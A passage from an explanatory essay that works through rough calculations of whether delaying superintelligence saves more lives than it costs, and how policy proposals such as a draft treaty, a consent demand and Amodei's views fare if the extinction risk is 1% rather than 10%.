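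A rough calculation compares these deaths with those a delay would prevent. About 62 million people die each year, out of a population of about 8.3 billion. Removing a 10% risk of extinction would save an average of 830 million people alive today, and removing a 1% risk would save 83 million. If superintelligence would eventually prevent half of all deaths, each year of delay would lead to 31 million more deaths. The table gives the share of deaths superintelligence would have to prevent before the deaths from a delay outnumbered the lives it saved.

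| Length of delay | Removes a 10% risk | Removes a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | delay always saves more | 67% |
| 10 years | delay always saves more | 13% |
| 30 years | 45% | 4.5% |

These figures include only people now alive and apply only if the delay removes the whole risk. If it removed only half of it, the percentages for a 1% risk would halve.

Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion would hold up fairly well even if their estimate of the risk were ten times too high. They regard extinction as close to certain, and a tenth of that is roughly the 10% that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable. The case for the draft treaty is more vulnerable to such an error, because the treaty might last for decades. If the risk were 1% and superintelligence could prevent even one death in 20, a 30-year halt would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Supporters would then have to appeal to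 the interests of future people or to consent.

Scher and colleagues also argue that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries to prevent disasters that are hundreds of times less likely than an AI catastrophe and would kill millions of times fewer people. That comparison would still hold if the risk from AI were 1%, but it supports strict rules better than a ban. A smaller risk would also make a treaty harder to keep. In the earlier race between two states, a state would expect to lose by cheating on a halt only if the risk exceeded 10%.

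The October statement's demand for public consent depends less on the estimated risk. At 1%, the risk of dying would still be about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over a decade, and most of the people exposed would have had no say. Voters might be more willing to accept a risk that low, but they would still have a claim to be consulted. The demand for scientific agreement would be easier to meet, though scientists who agreed on 1% might not call it safe.

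The employees' request would probably still be justified if extinction were unlikely, since they want only the means to slow down. The hotline and the promise to keep humans in charge of major attacks would probably be justified too, because they require little sacrifice and would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. The pope's concerns about work, freedom and war don't depend on the probability of extinction.

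Amodei's proposal falls between these and the treaty. Scher and colleagues report that he has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Even if the chance were only 1%, a two-year delay that removed all the risk would save more living people than would die because of it, unless superintelligence prevented over two thirds of deaths, which it could hardly do without slowing ageing. If the delay removed only half the risk, superintelligence would have to prevent over one third of deaths to outweigh the benefit, and cures for the major diseases might achieve that. His fear of large cyberattacks would be another reason to slow down, whatever the chance of extinction.

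The reason for the lower estimate would also matter. In his November essay, Amodei argues that AI has no fixed probability of disaster, because the danger depends on how people build it. If the estimate fell because companies had started testing their systems more thoroughly, it would rise again if they abandoned the tests. There would be less reason to wait if researchers had instead discovered that superintelligence was easier to control than they had feared.
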